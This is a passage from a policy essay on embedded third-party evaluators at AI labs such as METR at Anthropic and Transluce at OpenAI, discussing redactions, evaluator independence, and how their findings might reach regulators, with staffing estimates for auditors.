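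The last point is the most awkward for the November report, because a reader who cannot see the evidence has to trust METR's judgement of it, much as the FAA had to trust Boeing's engineers. Cotra accepted that evaluators would have to make some redactions to protect intellectual property. Anthropic's reason also has merit, because details that helped its rivals move faster could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But a company can give this reason for withholding almost anything about how it trains its models, so someone outside the company needs to judge whether it is valid.

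Transluce's agreement with OpenAI goes some way towards this. Disputes go first to a contact at the company, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will get a complete, unredacted copy of Transluce's findings. The committee can therefore see material the public cannot, but it is part of the foundation behind the company, not a government body.

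Labs also worry about outsiders' security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Each organisation that gets employee-like access is another place where a lab's secrets have to be protected.

### Dependence on goodwill

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic had published its terms. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence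 rules that apply to accountants.

Social ties are one way outsiders learn a field's language and hear about problems early, and METR does not appear to have favoured Anthropic in its conclusions so far. It has said publicly that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, and that the company may have missed its own warning threshold. But neither finding forced Anthropic to cancel a product. Nobody knows how the company would treat an evaluator whose report did, and an evaluator who expects to come back next year has a reason to avoid writing one.

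Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of placing resident inspectors in the largest banks. The evaluators do work inside the company, as those inspectors do, but they lack the same power, since a bank cannot end its supervision over a report it dislikes. In its defence, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

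### Getting the knowledge to a regulator

The easiest step would be to send officials the documents that evaluators already see. A law could require a lab to give its regulator the unredacted version of any embedded evaluator's report. Anthropic's stated reason for redaction would barely apply, since officials bound to secrecy do not build rival models, though leaks would remain a risk. In Europe, the AI Office already has the power to request information, and could ask Anthropic for the internal version of its Risk Report. Reading that version was enough for Jurkovic and colleagues to revise their view of Anthropic's monitoring.

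Documents would leave out what evaluators learned from conversations. A regulator could interview the evaluators, but they have promised the lab confidentiality. Legislators could release evaluators from that promise when they talk to the regulator, and protect lab employees who talk to evaluators. An evaluator could then pass on an engineer's doubt without first asking the company to confirm it, and officials could decide whether to investigate. The evaluators would do some of what Boeing's representatives were supposed to do for the FAA, without being employed by the company they evaluate.

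Some legislators want audits to be more than voluntary, and Illinois and Massachusetts have both taken up measures on the auditing of AI companies. Laws that call for audits need qualified auditors, but Veronica Irwin reported a shortage of them in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, published in Transformer on 13 November 2026.

The number of auditors needed may not be very large. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks (two and a half people for eleven weeks). Four assessments of that size each year at each of six labs would take about 660 person-weeks, or about 14 full-time staff, far fewer than the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. A complete audit would need far more people, since METR was mainly answering a single question, but the larger difficulty is finding auditors who can judge evidence that confuses the lab's own researchers, hold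 none of its shares, satisfy any cooling-off rule and pass its security checks. The people with the most relevant experience have often just left a lab and still own shares in it.

Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Large consulting firms such as Accenture could supply many more people who know how to audit a company, but those people would have to learn to recognise an odd training run or a badly designed test. If legislators require audits before enough auditors have learned this, firms may use checklists, which would confirm that a lab monitors its agents but not whether its engineers trust the monitoring.

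The draft SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This could answer Gyges's main objection, because a lab could not send home an official with a legal right to be there. But an official who needed the company's approval to interview an engineer, or its attestation before reporting a conversation to the agency, would face the same restrictions as Apollo. Like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, government evaluators would need the right to talk to anyone and to report to their own agency without the company's permission.

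Officials would also need experienced evaluators to learn from. In half a year, METR alone raised commitments worth nearly five times the budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing office. Officials could start by joining assessments that METR or Apollo was already doing. They would see which records the evaluators requested, hear employees' explanations directly, and compare their own reading of the evidence with the evaluators'.
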